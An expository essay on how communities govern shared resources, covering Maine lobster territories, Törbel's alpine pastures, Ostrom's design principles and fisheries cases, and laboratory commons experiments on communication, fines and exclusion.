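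Cultural group selection competes with the game-theoretic account only in part. Acheson co-wrote both, and he and Waring regard them as consistent. The game-theoretic account describes when a harbour gains by fighting, and group selection is meant to explain why its members cooperate. But defenders may have private reasons to take part, which would make group selection unnecessary to explain their cooperation. Waring and Acheson note that older men of high standing have better access to the preferred grounds and often leave the dangerous work to younger, "wilder" members. A young man might take the risk hoping to reach that position himself.

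In *Capturing the Commons*, a study of how the boundaries had changed, Acheson gave a less flattering explanation. He found that fishermen in these disputes had "artfully constructed" traditional boundaries that gave them more of the best bottom. On this account, boundaries shift as a by-product of fights over access, and conservation is secondary. The outcome in Muscongus Bay fits this explanation better than any in which the custom helps everyone, because the invaders gained while the gangs already there lost heavily.

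### The people outside and the feuds

Brewer (2012), in *Revisiting Maine's lobster commons*, drew on fieldwork between 1989 and 2012 to study crew members and neighbours who do not fish. They also depend on the fishery, but earlier accounts had mostly overlooked them. Licensed boat captains had long used threats, gossip and damage to gear to keep out newcomers without strong local ties, usually of kinship. Later they also used state regulation, which restricted entry mainly to teenagers willing to commit several years to lobstering. Brewer argues that this kept the benefits of record catches from spreading at a time when other work was scarce.

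Some feuds went beyond cutting lines. A conflict between Monhegan Island's fishermen and mainland crews destroyed much gear, and someone sank a Monhegan boat. An old *Bangor Daily News* report, *Violence flares in lobstermen's dispute*, describes a quarrel in Casco Bay in which two fishermen ended up in the harbour and somebody brandished a gun. *A Sea Change Off the Coast of Maine* (Saunders, 2011) examines a shooting on Matinicus Island and its aftermath.

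FiskerForum linked an outbreak of trap cutting, rammings and sinkings to a fall in the price of lobster from $4 a pound to $3, and the Casco Bay quarrel also came when prices were low. A lower price makes each lobster less worth fighting over, but a fisherman with fixed payments to meet needs a fixed income, much as the sunbird needs a fixed amount. If he needs $80,000 a year, he must land 20,000 pounds at $4 and almost 26,700 at $3. If his own ground cannot supply the difference, he has to look elsewhere.

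### The state as a guard

Perry thinks such pressure exposes a flaw in Acheson's account. Perry argues that under unusual financial stress even members of a close-knit group may stop following informal property rules, so that the state has to step in, whereas earlier scholars had seen outsiders as the main danger to those rules. Commons that escape Hardin's tragedy may do so only in good times. Perry concedes that the record is too thin to show a general breakdown but still calls Acheson's thesis "misconceived", which is a strong verdict to base on such evidence.

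The collapse of the fishery between the world wars supports part of Perry's argument. Landings fell to 5.5 million pounds in 1933, from a more usual 15 to 22 million (Acheson and Gardner, 2014, *Fishing failure and success in the Gulf of Maine*). Illegal fishing was rife as the shortage weakened obedience to existing rules, and nearly a third of lobstermen left the industry between 1928 and 1932. But the crisis also built support for a new rule, which helped to end a political deadlock that had lasted since 1905. In 1933 the legislature set both a minimum and a maximum size for lobsters that fishermen could sell, which protected large breeding animals. It is hard to tell how the shortage affected territorial fighting, because the spread of engines in the 1920s had also caused conflicts.

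Since then the state has taken over some of the guarding. In 1998, after the conflict with mainland crews, it closed the waters within two miles of Monhegan to boats from other harbours. The islanders accepted stricter conservation rules than the rest of Maine. State wardens enforced the boundary, which in terms of the game shifted much of the cost of defence from the islanders to taxpayers.

A 1995 law divided the whole coast into seven zones. Licence holders in each zone can adopt rules, such as trap limits, by a two-thirds vote, and within three years every zone had set a limit of 600 to 800 traps per boat. Brewer found that the limits probably slowed the growth in traps but did not reduce the total, because fishermen who had used few traps now had reason to use more.

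Official boundaries also created new disputes. In 2016 the state offered a $15,000 reward for information about trap cutting along the line between zones B and C. In the notice, reprinted by Saving Seafood (2016), the commissioner described the incidents as territorial disputes among a few harvesters. Maine Sea Grant's *The Lobster Gangs of Maine in a changing fishery* records landings of more than 132 million pounds that year, so an overall shortage of lobsters cannot have been the cause.

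A growing number of fishermen can put pressure on territorial boundaries even when lobsters are plentiful. For her thesis, *The lobster gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, Cardoso (2020) worked for a season on a Bar Harbor boat and asked captains to map where they fished. Bar Harbor had once controlled most of Frenchman Bay but had lost a large part of it to newer harbours at the head of the bay. The fishermen blamed a loss of respect for the old lines and a rise in licence holders, which they attributed largely to a licence programme for students. Cardoso's maps of the bay mostly reflect Bar Harbor's view, because they rest on nine captains from there and only two from the upper bay. Further offshore, where crews follow the lobsters in winter, she found that captains were less territorial and tolerated boats from other harbours.

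Legal scholars have also taken up the question. Saunders uses Matinicus to consider whether the law should recognise a community's right to a shared resource that it manages well. Such a right would reduce the need to cut traps, but it would also give legal force to the exclusion that Brewer criticises.

### Falling catches, 2021 to 2026

Maine's lobster catch has fallen every year since 2021, from more than 110 million pounds that year to 78.8 million in 2025, the lowest total since 2008 (WBUR, 2026). Some scientists blame warming water that drives lobsters towards Canada. Fishermen also made over 21,000 fewer trips in 2025 than in 2024, as costs rose and tariffs unsettled the market, so that year's drop in catch overstates the loss of lobsters. But in October 2025 regulators reported that the stock had declined by 34 per cent since 2018 in its most important grounds and that overfishing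 was taking place (Saving Seafood, *Lobster Population Falls off New England*, 2025).

If lobsters move from one gang's ground to another's, the shortage is uneven, and the simple game predicts more invasions. This may be happening at the Canadian border, in an area that both countries claim and fishermen call the Gray Zone. SeafoodSource reported in *Knives out on Maine-Canada border* that Canada's fisheries department had acknowledged that American fishermen had been placing traps on the Canadian side since August 2024. But the two countries have long disagreed about the area, and the report does not show that the Americans were following lobsters.

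In Maine, two disputes from late 2026 involved courts and wardens. Betts (2026) reports in *A Maine lobster turf war is over* that a fishermen's co-operative asked a court to act against a seafood company whose vessel was limiting access to a wharf at Spruce Head. The co-operative dropped the request once the company moved the vessel. In November, officials accused a lobsterman from Surry of setting 17 traps over the 800-trap limit, off Mount Desert Island. They had hidden tracking devices on his boat, according to Martin (2026) in *Maine lobsterman forfeits excess traps*. He was also charged with overfishing in a neighbouring zone, an offence that a harbour gang might once have punished by cutting his traps loose.

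## Törbel's alpine pastures, and Ostrom's comparison of commons that lasted and failed

Törbel is a farming village of about 600 people in the canton of Valais, in southern Switzerland. Its families own their hay meadows, grain fields and vineyards privately, but in summer their cows graze together on a high pasture, or alp, that belongs to the village. Unlike Maine's harbour gangs, the villagers excluded outsiders with a written rule, which they adopted more than five centuries ago and backed with fines.

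### The charter of 1483 and the wintering rule

On 1 February 1483, 22 named residents met in the town of Visp and formed an association to regulate the alp, the forest and the waste land. The anthropologist Netting (1976) consulted the village archive and describes their agreement in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*. A foreigner who bought land in Törbel gained no right to graze animals on the alp or fell timber. Those who already held land and water rights kept the power to decide whom to admit.

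Such a bar protects members' earnings even from newcomers who would obey all the rules. If the five-user fishery admits a sixth user and all six keep to the group's best plan, each earns 600 instead of 720. As on the Maine islands, the bar also lets members hold back without outsiders taking what they leave.

A regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. Without such a rule, a villager in the position of Hardin's herdsman could buy a cow in spring, fatten her on the common grass and sell her in autumn. Under the rule, he first needed enough hay from private meadow to feed the extra cow through the winter, a cost he could not pass on to his neighbours. Meadow was scarce, and by 1672 land had become so expensive that the village capped its price.

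However, the rule ties the size of the herd to the supply of hay, not to the grass on the alp. Netting notes that families regularly raised the yield of their meadows with water and manure, and a family that did so could send more cows whether or not the alp could feed them. The rule therefore prevents overgrazing only while winter hay is scarcer than summer grass, and it gives the largest share of the common grass to the families with the most meadow of their own. Villagers had another check on overgrazing, because cows on a worn-out pasture soon give less milk, and owners went up on Sundays to look at their cows.

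Netting explains the mix of private and common land by how people used each kind. A good meadow gives two hay crops a year from a small plot. Similar conditions, with dense and predictable food, led foragers in the Great Basin to hold territories. The alp, above 2,000 metres, grows thin grass over a wide area, and the best grazing shifts from place to place. Fencing it into private parcels would have been expensive, and a few herdsmen could mind the whole village's cows while everyone else made hay. Like the San of the Kalahari, the villagers kept strangers off their sparse land by controlling who belonged to the group that used it.

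Netting thinks population pressure led Törbel's villagers to close their community in 1483. Lowland towns were also buying more cattle and cheese around that time, which would have made grazing rights more valuable. The 1483 charter fits either explanation, so it is weak evidence that scarcity alone leads people to exclude others.

### Who collected the fines

Ostrom (1990) made Törbel the first long-lasting case in *Governing the Commons*. She was interested in how villagers enforced the grazing limit, because enforcement can put one person at risk for the benefit of the whole group, as when a lobsterman cuts an intruder's traps. In Törbel, an official called the Gewalthaber fined anyone who exceeded his quota, and he kept half the money.

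If an illegal cow earns her owner 30 and the official always catches him, a fine of 40 is enough to deter him. If the official catches only one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 300. Cheating on the alp was easy to catch because the village had to count the cows as soon as they went up. Each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many cows it had sent, so a cow that escaped the count would have brought her owner no cheese.

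An official who keeps part of each fine can still gain by taking a bribe. If he keeps 20 of a fine of 40, a secret bribe of 30 leaves both him and the cheat better off. A public count makes the bribe harder to hide but doesn't rule it out.

The villagers shared out timber in a way that needed even less policing. The forester marked the trees, teams of households felled them and stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and the households then drew lots for the piles. Because no household knew which pile it would get, none gained by making one pile better than the others. Nobody was allowed to fell trees at any other time, so anyone who did was plainly breaking the rule.

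Netting did not present Törbel as typical, but Ostrom cites a review of the German-language literature in which four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory is common property of some kind and reports of overgrazing are rare. In some of the reported cases, several villages used the same alp without joint rules. She also cites a comparison of 245 grazing areas in which common alps gave less milk than private ones. Common ownership may be less productive, or people may tend to leave the poorer land in common, as Netting's argument implies.

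### Hardin's pasture and real ones

Critics cited Törbel as evidence that Hardin had mistaken open access for a commons. Netting remarked in a footnote that the villagers had avoided Hardin's tragedy by a democratic decision. In *Uncommon Equity* (1993), Netting denied that grazing lands like Törbel's had ever been open access.

The mistake mattered because Hardin based his remedies on it. Feeny (1990) points out that in a later paper Hardin recognised just two solutions, private enterprise and government control, and Törbel's alp fits neither. Government control can even create the open access it is meant to prevent. According to Ostrom, when Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers felt they had lost control of them and began to overcut. In 1978 the government began to return forest land to the villages, with encouraging results for replanting.

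Hardin partly conceded the historical point. He wrote in *Science* in 1998 that, judging by his critics, his weightiest mistake had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged". His argument survives the correction, since enough herdsmen will still ruin a pasture that nobody manages. Ostrom accepts this, and thinks models like his predicted the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries well enough. But the correction doesn't explain how users come to manage a pasture. In 1968 Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which is a fair description of villagers who vote to fine themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether users need a government to impose such rules for them.

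### Taking turns at Alanya

About 100 fishers worked close to shore at Alanya, on the coast of Turkey, in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they competed for the best sites, sometimes violently, and the search for a good place raised everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years experimenting with rules before the fishers had the system that Ostrom describes from Fikret Berkes's fieldwork.

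Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence and name every usable site. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for their starting places. Every day until January each boat moves one site east, and from then until May one site west, because the fish migrate along the coast and back.

Suppose ten boats share ten sites, one yielding 100 a day and the others 20 each. Without a rule, the crew at the best site earns 80 more than any other crew, so each crew has a reason to race for it or drive off whoever got there first. If every crew spends 8 a day on racing, together they use up the whole 80. If they rotate, each crew gets the best site every tenth day and averages 28 a day.

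Rotation also gives each crew a reason to guard its own site. The crew whose turn it is goes to the good site at dawn to fish, so it can keep watch without extra effort, and it will meet any crew that has left a poor site to fish there. The rightful crew would lose 80 by swapping places, so it has more reason to object than anyone else. The other crews will support it, because they want the same support when their own turns come. Nobody needs to guard the poor sites. If the crew entitled to the good site stays in harbour with a broken engine, a trespasser may go unnoticed, but he takes little from anyone.

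According to Ostrom, crews were willing to defend their turns by force. Such force would be a sanction rather than an attack, because the intruder had agreed to the rotation. In practice, the fishers dealt with the few offences at the local coffeehouse.

Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to analyse lotteries for fishing sites. He treats them as a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random draw assigns each player an action and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others comply. He argues that these lotteries are fair and raise the total expected value of the fishery, because crews stop interfering with each other.

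Fishers gain nothing by fighting over a site under this system, but it does not limit the number of boats. Anyone with a licence can join the list in September. If 20 boats took turns at the ten sites, each would average 14 instead of 28. Ostrom therefore rated Alanya's arrangements as fragile, although they were working when Berkes studied them.

### Mawelle, where the fishers could not keep newcomers out

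Newcomers overwhelmed a similar system at Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka. Fishers took turns hauling half-mile-long nets onto a beach that had room for two nets at a time. Paul Alexander, whose study Ostrom retells, spent two years in the village and never saw a quarrel over whose turn it was, although three murders and seventeen other serious assaults took place while he was there.

The fishers could make good use of 20 to 30 nets, but once the beach was full, another net added nothing to the catch. Eight men owned each net, so with 20 nets a man with one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. If his two sons inherited the share jointly, each would get 1/320. If one son inherited the share and the other helped to build a 21st net, each would get 1/168. The family's portion would nearly double, and everyone else's would fall by about 5 per cent.

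Fish prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. A 1933 law had capped the number at the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it. In the 1960s two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more nets, bringing the total to 108. The established owners kept the new nets out for a while by restarting the sequence at net 1 before the newcomers' turn came. In 1966 both sides launched at once. They brawled at sea, a boat overturned, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. Later somebody burned several nets in fights between the factions. In 1971 the average net went into the water seven times.

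Mawelle's fishers understood what was happening and had a rotation that worked, but they lacked the power to refuse newcomers because a patron in the capital could overrule them. Rising fish prices and population growth created the pressure, with no sign that the fish had become scarcer. In this respect the case resembles the enclosure of the English commons when wool became profitable.

At Bodrum, 400 kilometres west of Alanya, about 400 fishers had no workable rules. They belonged to six groups with different gear and interests. The government encouraged some of them to buy trawlers but seldom enforced the three-mile limit meant to keep trawlers away from the small boats. The total catch stayed about the same, while the catch for a given effort fell sharply.

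### Eight design principles

Ostrom compared these cases with others, including Japanese mountain villages and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She concluded that the long-lasting ones shared seven features, and that the larger of them shared an eighth. She called these features design principles, but did not claim that any was strictly necessary. Törbel has the first seven. The following ratings for the three fisheries are hers.

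| Design principle | Alanya | Mawelle | Bodrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it | No | No | No |
| 2. Rules on taking that suit local conditions and match what each user contributes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect | Weak | No | No |
| 4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Yes | Yes | No |
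| 5. Penalties that start small and rise with the offence | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Weak | No | No |
| 7. A government that lets users make their own rules | Weak | No | Weak |
| 8. For parts of a larger system, several layers of organisation | Not relevant | No | No |

Fines in the commons that lasted were low, often a small fraction of what a user could gain by cheating. Ostrom explains this by supposing that most users will keep a rule as long as most others do. Users who check on their neighbours therefore learn whether it still makes sense to obey the rule themselves. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that somebody is watching.

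Shortages affected enforcement differently in two of her Japanese examples. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one village stole wood from the common forest. Inspectors kept quiet because they felt sorry for the thieves and expected the trouble to pass. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, all the men patrolled the irrigation dikes together every night, because even the guards were tempted to break them. Breaking a dike could take a great deal of water from other farmers, while stealing a tree did the forest little harm.

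### Testing the principles

Ostrom acknowledged that her cases were not a random sample, and that she had chosen the successful ones because they had lasted. This is a serious limitation, because if boundaries made no difference to survival and 90 per cent of medieval villages had clear ones, about 90 per cent of the surviving villages would have them too. Testing whether boundaries matter requires comparing the survivors with failures. Her comparison included only a few failures, none of which met more than three of the principles, and she already knew they had failed when she rated them.

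In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies. They scored each study from 1 (strong evidence against the principles) to 5 (strong support), and the average was 3.73. They also coded 77 cases, noting where possible whether each principle was present and whether users had managed the resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each.

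| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
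| 4. Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Several layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The data on membership cover 30 failures as well as 33 successes, which partly answers the objection about survivors. Success is also much more closely associated with clear membership than with clear limits to the resource.

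The counts still depend on which commons researchers chose to study. A researcher who finds a thriving forest may also look harder for the rules behind it. Cox and colleagues worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, but studies that never mentioned her principles supported them at least as well as studies designed to test them. Cause and effect are harder to separate. In a study of 95 Indian forests that the review cites, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition.

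Rules that suit local conditions may have to change when conditions do. Cox and colleagues describe Peruvian irrigators who normally share water in proportion to their fields, but in a drought make sure every household gets enough to subsist. If the supply halves, proportional shares could push the smallest farms below the survival threshold, and their owners would have little to lose by breaking a dike. The drought rule removes that motive without expelling anyone.

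*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara, 2016) looks for combinations of principles in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Clear membership mattered most where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered most where it stays in place. The membership result makes sense, because a group cannot fence in fish but can decide who catches them. Rules that suited local conditions and matched benefits to contributions were important for every kind of resource.

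### Who pays for a clear boundary

The first principle amounts to exclusion by rule, and the tests don't measure most of the harm this does. Cox and colleagues coded whether users had sustained the resource but not what happened to the people they excluded, so a pasture that stays green because the landless may not use it counts as a success. Barnett (2020) observes in *Defining Success in the Commons* that the field has no agreed definition of success, and that an outcome may be a success for some people but not for others in the same place.

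Critics of the boundary principle usually object that it is too rigid. In the Sahel, for example, herding groups have overlapping zones and negotiate access as the need arises. A fixed boundary could leave a herd without grass when the rain falls on the other side. These critics want boundaries that people can renegotiate, rather than open access.

According to Swissinfo, women from elsewhere could become Törbel villagers by marrying in. But Netting told Ostrom that the children of a Törbel woman who married an outsider had no right to the commons, even though they could inherit her private land. Some of the villagers' own sons and daughters also bore the burden of limited land. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, frequent celibacy and emigration kept the population within what the land could feed.

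In 1514 some of those without grazing rights raised 850 Bernese pounds to buy the Oberaaralp, a pasture about 70 kilometres away above the Grimsel Pass. Netting records that within 50 years it too was communal property.

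## Laboratory commons, with talk, fines and territories

Ostrom's long-lived commons alone could not show whether talk, rules or fines had restrained their users. In a laboratory, experimenters can give several groups the same resource, let only some of them talk or fine each other, and compare what the groups earn. Ostrom ran such experiments at Indiana University with James Walker and Roy Gardner, the economist who later modelled Maine's lobster territories. Their 1992 paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested promises alone, fines alone, and promises followed by fines.

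### Eight players and a shared pool

Eight people sat at separate computers for 20 to 30 rounds. In each round every player received 10 tokens, or 25 in some versions, and divided them between two investments. A token in the safe investment always earned 5 cents. The other investment was a shared pool, whose output depended on X, the number of tokens that all eight put in together. Each player's share of the output matched his share of the tokens. Ostrom (2005), in her book *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, gives the formula for the pool's output in cents:

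23X − 0.25X²

Each token could have earned 5 cents elsewhere, so the pool's surplus is 18X − 0.25X², or a quarter of X(72 − X). This is the five-user fishery with different numbers. The surplus peaks at 324 cents a round when the group invests 36 tokens, or 4.5 each. In the Nash equilibrium each player invests 8 tokens, and the total of 64 yields a surplus of 128 cents, or 39 per cent of the maximum. The surplus falls to zero at 72 tokens, and beyond that the players earn less than if they had put nothing in the pool. Eight players can invest at most 80 tokens if they have 10 each, but 200 if they have 25 each.

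Players overused the pool, as the theory predicts, but hardly anyone invested the predicted eight tokens. One rule players described afterwards was to invest more whenever the pool had just paid more than 5 cents a token, and less when it had paid less. The pool pays 5 cents a token when X is 72, so people who follow this rule push the surplus towards zero. Gordon's fishermen do the same when they look only at what the average boat makes. Investment in the experiments rose until returns collapsed, then fell back and rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed simulated players with simple rules of this kind, and their investment rose and fell in the same way.

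### Promises and fines

In some versions the players could leave their computers and talk face to face, either once or before every round. They then went back and chose in private, and the experimenters did not enforce their agreements. Game theorists call such unenforced talk "cheap talk" and expect it to have no effect.

In the versions with fines, the screen showed how much each player, identified by number, had invested. After ten rounds, the experimenters let anyone pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The experimenters introduced this rule, but the players decided whom to fine. In a last version, players who already had experience of the game met and voted on whether to have fines and how large they should be.

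Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports the following averages for players with 25 tokens each, as shares of the largest possible surplus.

| What the group could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines imposed, no talk | 37% | 9% |
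| One discussion, fines imposed | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Her 2005 book lists −3 per cent in the first row and 62 per cent in the third. These figures probably differ from the ones here because the averages cover different rounds, but the ranking is the same.

Talk worked even better for players with 10 tokens, who reached 99 per cent of the possible surplus when they could meet before every round, against 34 per cent without talk. They broke their agreements 5 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for players with 25 tokens. The formula suggests that players with 25 tokens cheated more often because they could gain more from it. If seven players keep to 4.5 tokens each, the eighth earns most by investing about 20, which a player with 10 tokens cannot do. Ostrom compares the players with 10 tokens to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws,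 and those with 25 to farmers using chain saws.

Discussion did more than help players find the best plan. In a related experiment, the economist Moir only told players which investments would earn the group the most, and the announcement affected just the next round. Players who met could also make promises, judge whether others meant them, and complain. They could tell from the total that somebody had cheated, though not who, and a remark about an unnamed "scumbucket" was often enough to make the cheat cooperate again.

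Four of the six groups that could vote on fines adopted them, at between 10 cents and a dollar. These four reached 93 per cent of the maximum, broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time and hardly needed to fine anyone. The two groups that refused fines reached 56 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time, according to Ostrom (1998) in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. But six groups are very few, and they chose for themselves whether to adopt fines. The four that did may already have been readier to keep a promise, so the difference in results could owe as much to the people as to the fines.

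### Why fines without talk did so little

Suppose eight players are each investing 8 tokens, and a fine persuades one of them to cut back to 4.5. Cutting back loses him only about 3 cents a round, so even a 10-cent fine should be enough if he expects another. Each of the other seven gains 7 cents a round whether or not they paid to impose the fine, so standard theory predicts that nobody will pay. But players fined each other a great deal, and more often when imposing a fine cost them less.

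Players fined each other so much that fees and fines used up 28 percentage points of the possible surplus, or about 90 cents a round, and left the group worse off than if nobody had been able to fine. The players also had no agreed limit, so anyone who was fined could only guess what he had done wrong.

Most fines fell on heavy users, but a few players who had been fined guessed badly at who was responsible and fined those who had invested least. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge." Such a fine is an attack rather than a sanction, because the victim had broken no rule and had shown the most restraint. The motive need not be spite, since a player who hits back may hope that others will leave him alone in later rounds.

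A rule from the Italian Alps avoids this problem. For centuries, villagers there could report a neighbour who overused the commons and usually received part of the fine, much as Törbel's official did. Marco Casari and Charles Plott tested a version with students at the California Institute of Technology. A player could pay to inspect another and collected a fine only if that person had exceeded an announced limit, so nobody could lose money for holding back. With strong fines, groups earned 94 per cent of the maximum, or 77 per cent after inspection fees. Groups without inspection earned 28 per cent, but the comparison is rough because Casari and Plott had also changed the payoffs. The players who used the pool least were the keenest inspectors. Casari and Plott think some players enjoyed catching others, and that the rule made their spite useful by directing it at real offenders.

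The case for letting players fine each other freely is weaker. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that fines raised neither cooperation nor yield in a game with similarly curved payoffs, even when players could also talk. Talk was significantly more effective than fines.

### Two players outside the room

Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker tested how much it matters when an agreement leaves some users out, by letting six of the eight players meet while two stayed outside. Ostrom reports that these groups reached 6 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with 73 per cent when all eight could talk. The six agreed in fewer than a third of the rounds and broke their agreements half the time. If total use was too high, any of them could blame the outsiders. The six invested 9 tokens each, more than the equilibrium, and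 the outsiders invested 9.9.

In another version the experimenters limited each outsider to between 4 and 12 tokens. The outsiders still took more than the insiders, 8.3 tokens against 5.6, and earned more, but the insiders kept their agreements and the group reached 80 per cent. Each version had only three groups, and the limit had already raised the surplus before anyone talked. Still, the results help to explain why the lobstermen of the Maine islands and the villagers of Törbel kept strangers out before they restrained themselves. They also suggest that insiders can tolerate a few free riders if they know the most those people can take. An enforceable cap on outsiders may therefore serve the group nearly as well as expelling them, though here the experimenters enforced it.

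### Tokens that regrow on a screen

In the 1992 game, the pool was fully restored each round, however badly players had treated it in the round before. Later experiments added a stock that players could destroy, as a fleet can destroy a fishery. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) had groups of five players share a grid of 29 by 29 cells on a computer screen. Each player moved a figure with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew at a rate that depended on how many the players had left uncollected.

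The field started with 210 tokens, which filled a quarter of its cells. The best plan was to keep about half the cells full for most of a four-minute period and clear the field at the end, which would bring in 665 tokens on average. Players therefore had to wait at first while the field filled up. If only one player waited, the other four collected the tokens he had left.

The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played six periods, three of them without talk or fines. In the other three, players could send each other text messages before the period, pay one token to take two from someone else during it, or do both. Groups that started with neither option emptied the field within about 90 seconds and had nothing left to collect for the rest of the four minutes. They emptied it even faster in the second and third periods.

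When players could exchange messages, groups collected about 92 more tokens a period than the baseline of around 300. They typically agreed not to collect tokens for a set time. The benefit lasted, since groups that began with talk did not earn significantly less once the experimenters stopped allowing it. Allowing fines added about 4 tokens, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Players in this game used fines sparingly, about three times a period when they couldn't talk and twice when they could. In half the periods when fines were possible, nobody used them. Players who couldn't talk often said they had feared retaliation. They had some reason to, as 13 per cent of those who lost tokens to a fine retaliated, compared with 9 per cent where players had talked. Players who had discussed a plan slowed down after someone fined them, but those with no plan carried on as before, perhaps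 because they couldn't tell whether the fine was for their speed, their location or the number of tokens they had taken.

Groups that could both talk and fine each other in the first three periods did worse when they lost both options, unlike groups that had only been able to talk. The drop occurred in groups that had actually used fines. Janssen and colleagues infer that fining weakens agreements. But groups with more cheats may have fined more, and their cooperation may have broken down even without fines.

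### Dividing the field

*TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), named after fishery managers' abbreviation for territorial use rights, describes how groups invented their own rules in a similar token game. The field was open to everyone in all three rounds, and groups that could not talk exhausted it quickly. Groups that met face to face divided the space into territories or found other ways to slow their harvesting.

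If five people split a field of 841 cells evenly, each has about 168, and a player who waits to collect tokens gets the benefit himself as long as the others keep out. In the York experiment on violence, a player had to destroy part of the pool to get a private half, whereas players who divide the field by agreement lose nothing. They also don't need to chase intruders, as a sunbird does, because everybody can see a player's figure cross the line, but nothing stops the intruder from picking up tokens on the other side.

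In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), players could invest in changing the field from open access to private property, and half of them did. Players who had experienced private property made different choices once the field was open again. These territories were unusually harmless, however, because every player got a patch. In Maine or Törbel, a boundary leaves some people with nothing, and they have the strongest reason to fight it. Commons Harvest, a computer game modelled on these experiments, replaces the students with twelve learning programs.

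### Students, villagers and the absence of weapons

Most of these players were students, and they had little at stake. In the 1992 game, a player with 25 tokens would earn only about 13 cents more a round at the optimum than at the equilibrium. The 92 extra tokens that a group gained by talking were worth 37 cents per person.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran the same kind of game with more than 200 villagers in rural Colombia who cut wood or drew water from real commons. They chose how many months a year to spend gathering wood in an imaginary forest. Ostrom reports that they earned 58 per cent of the best possible return when they could not talk and 76 per cent when they could. They took home an average of 7,884 pesos for two or three hours, slightly more than a day's wage. Neither student habits nor trivial sums can therefore explain the gain from talking. Talking helped less in groups whose members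 differed more in wealth.

Cardenas and two colleagues also tested a rule, imposed from outside, that limited each villager to the level of use that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under this rule harvested more than villagers who had no rule but could talk to each other. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out concern for the group. More frequent inspections might have worked better.

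Even with higher payments, players in these games could not have fallen below a survival threshold, since they went home with money however badly they managed the resource. They also had no way to remove a rival. A fine took a player's earnings but left him with a full set of tokens for the next round, or with a figure that could go on collecting. Even if players in the 1992 game had been able to expel one of the eight, each of the rest would have gained only about 4 cents a round at the equilibrium. The experiments are good evidence that people will pay to hurt someone who takes too much, but they can't show whether people would hurt a well-behaved neighbour to have fewer competitors.

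Larger endowments put the pool under more pressure, much as better boats do in a fishery. Players overused it more and broke more promises. They might also have tried to exclude someone, but the rules provided no way to do so.

### Cutting people off for a while

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a computer program the power to exclude players. In each round of their game, the program divided a pool among several people. Each person could keep their share or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew before going back into the pool. If people kept too much, the pool ran down.

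Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used reinforcement learning to find an allocation rule that maximized these simulated players' total earnings, and tried the rule on real people. The learned rule temporarily gave less to anyone who had failed to give back. It was also more generous when the pool was full than when it was low.

An example with invented numbers shows why the punishment should end. Suppose the program gives each player 10, and whatever players give back grows by 40 per cent. A player who gives back 8 adds 11.2 to the pool, so he keeps 2 and the pool still gains 1.2. If he gives back nothing, the pool loses 10. If the program then gave people shares strictly in proportion to what they last returned, one lapse would shut him out for good, because he would receive nothing and so have nothing to return. If it gives him 2 instead,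 the pool loses only 2 if he lapses again, and he can earn back his full share by returning most of what he gets. The pool therefore loses by expelling anyone who might reform, whereas in a fishery the other users gain from having one person fewer, even if he keeps every rule.

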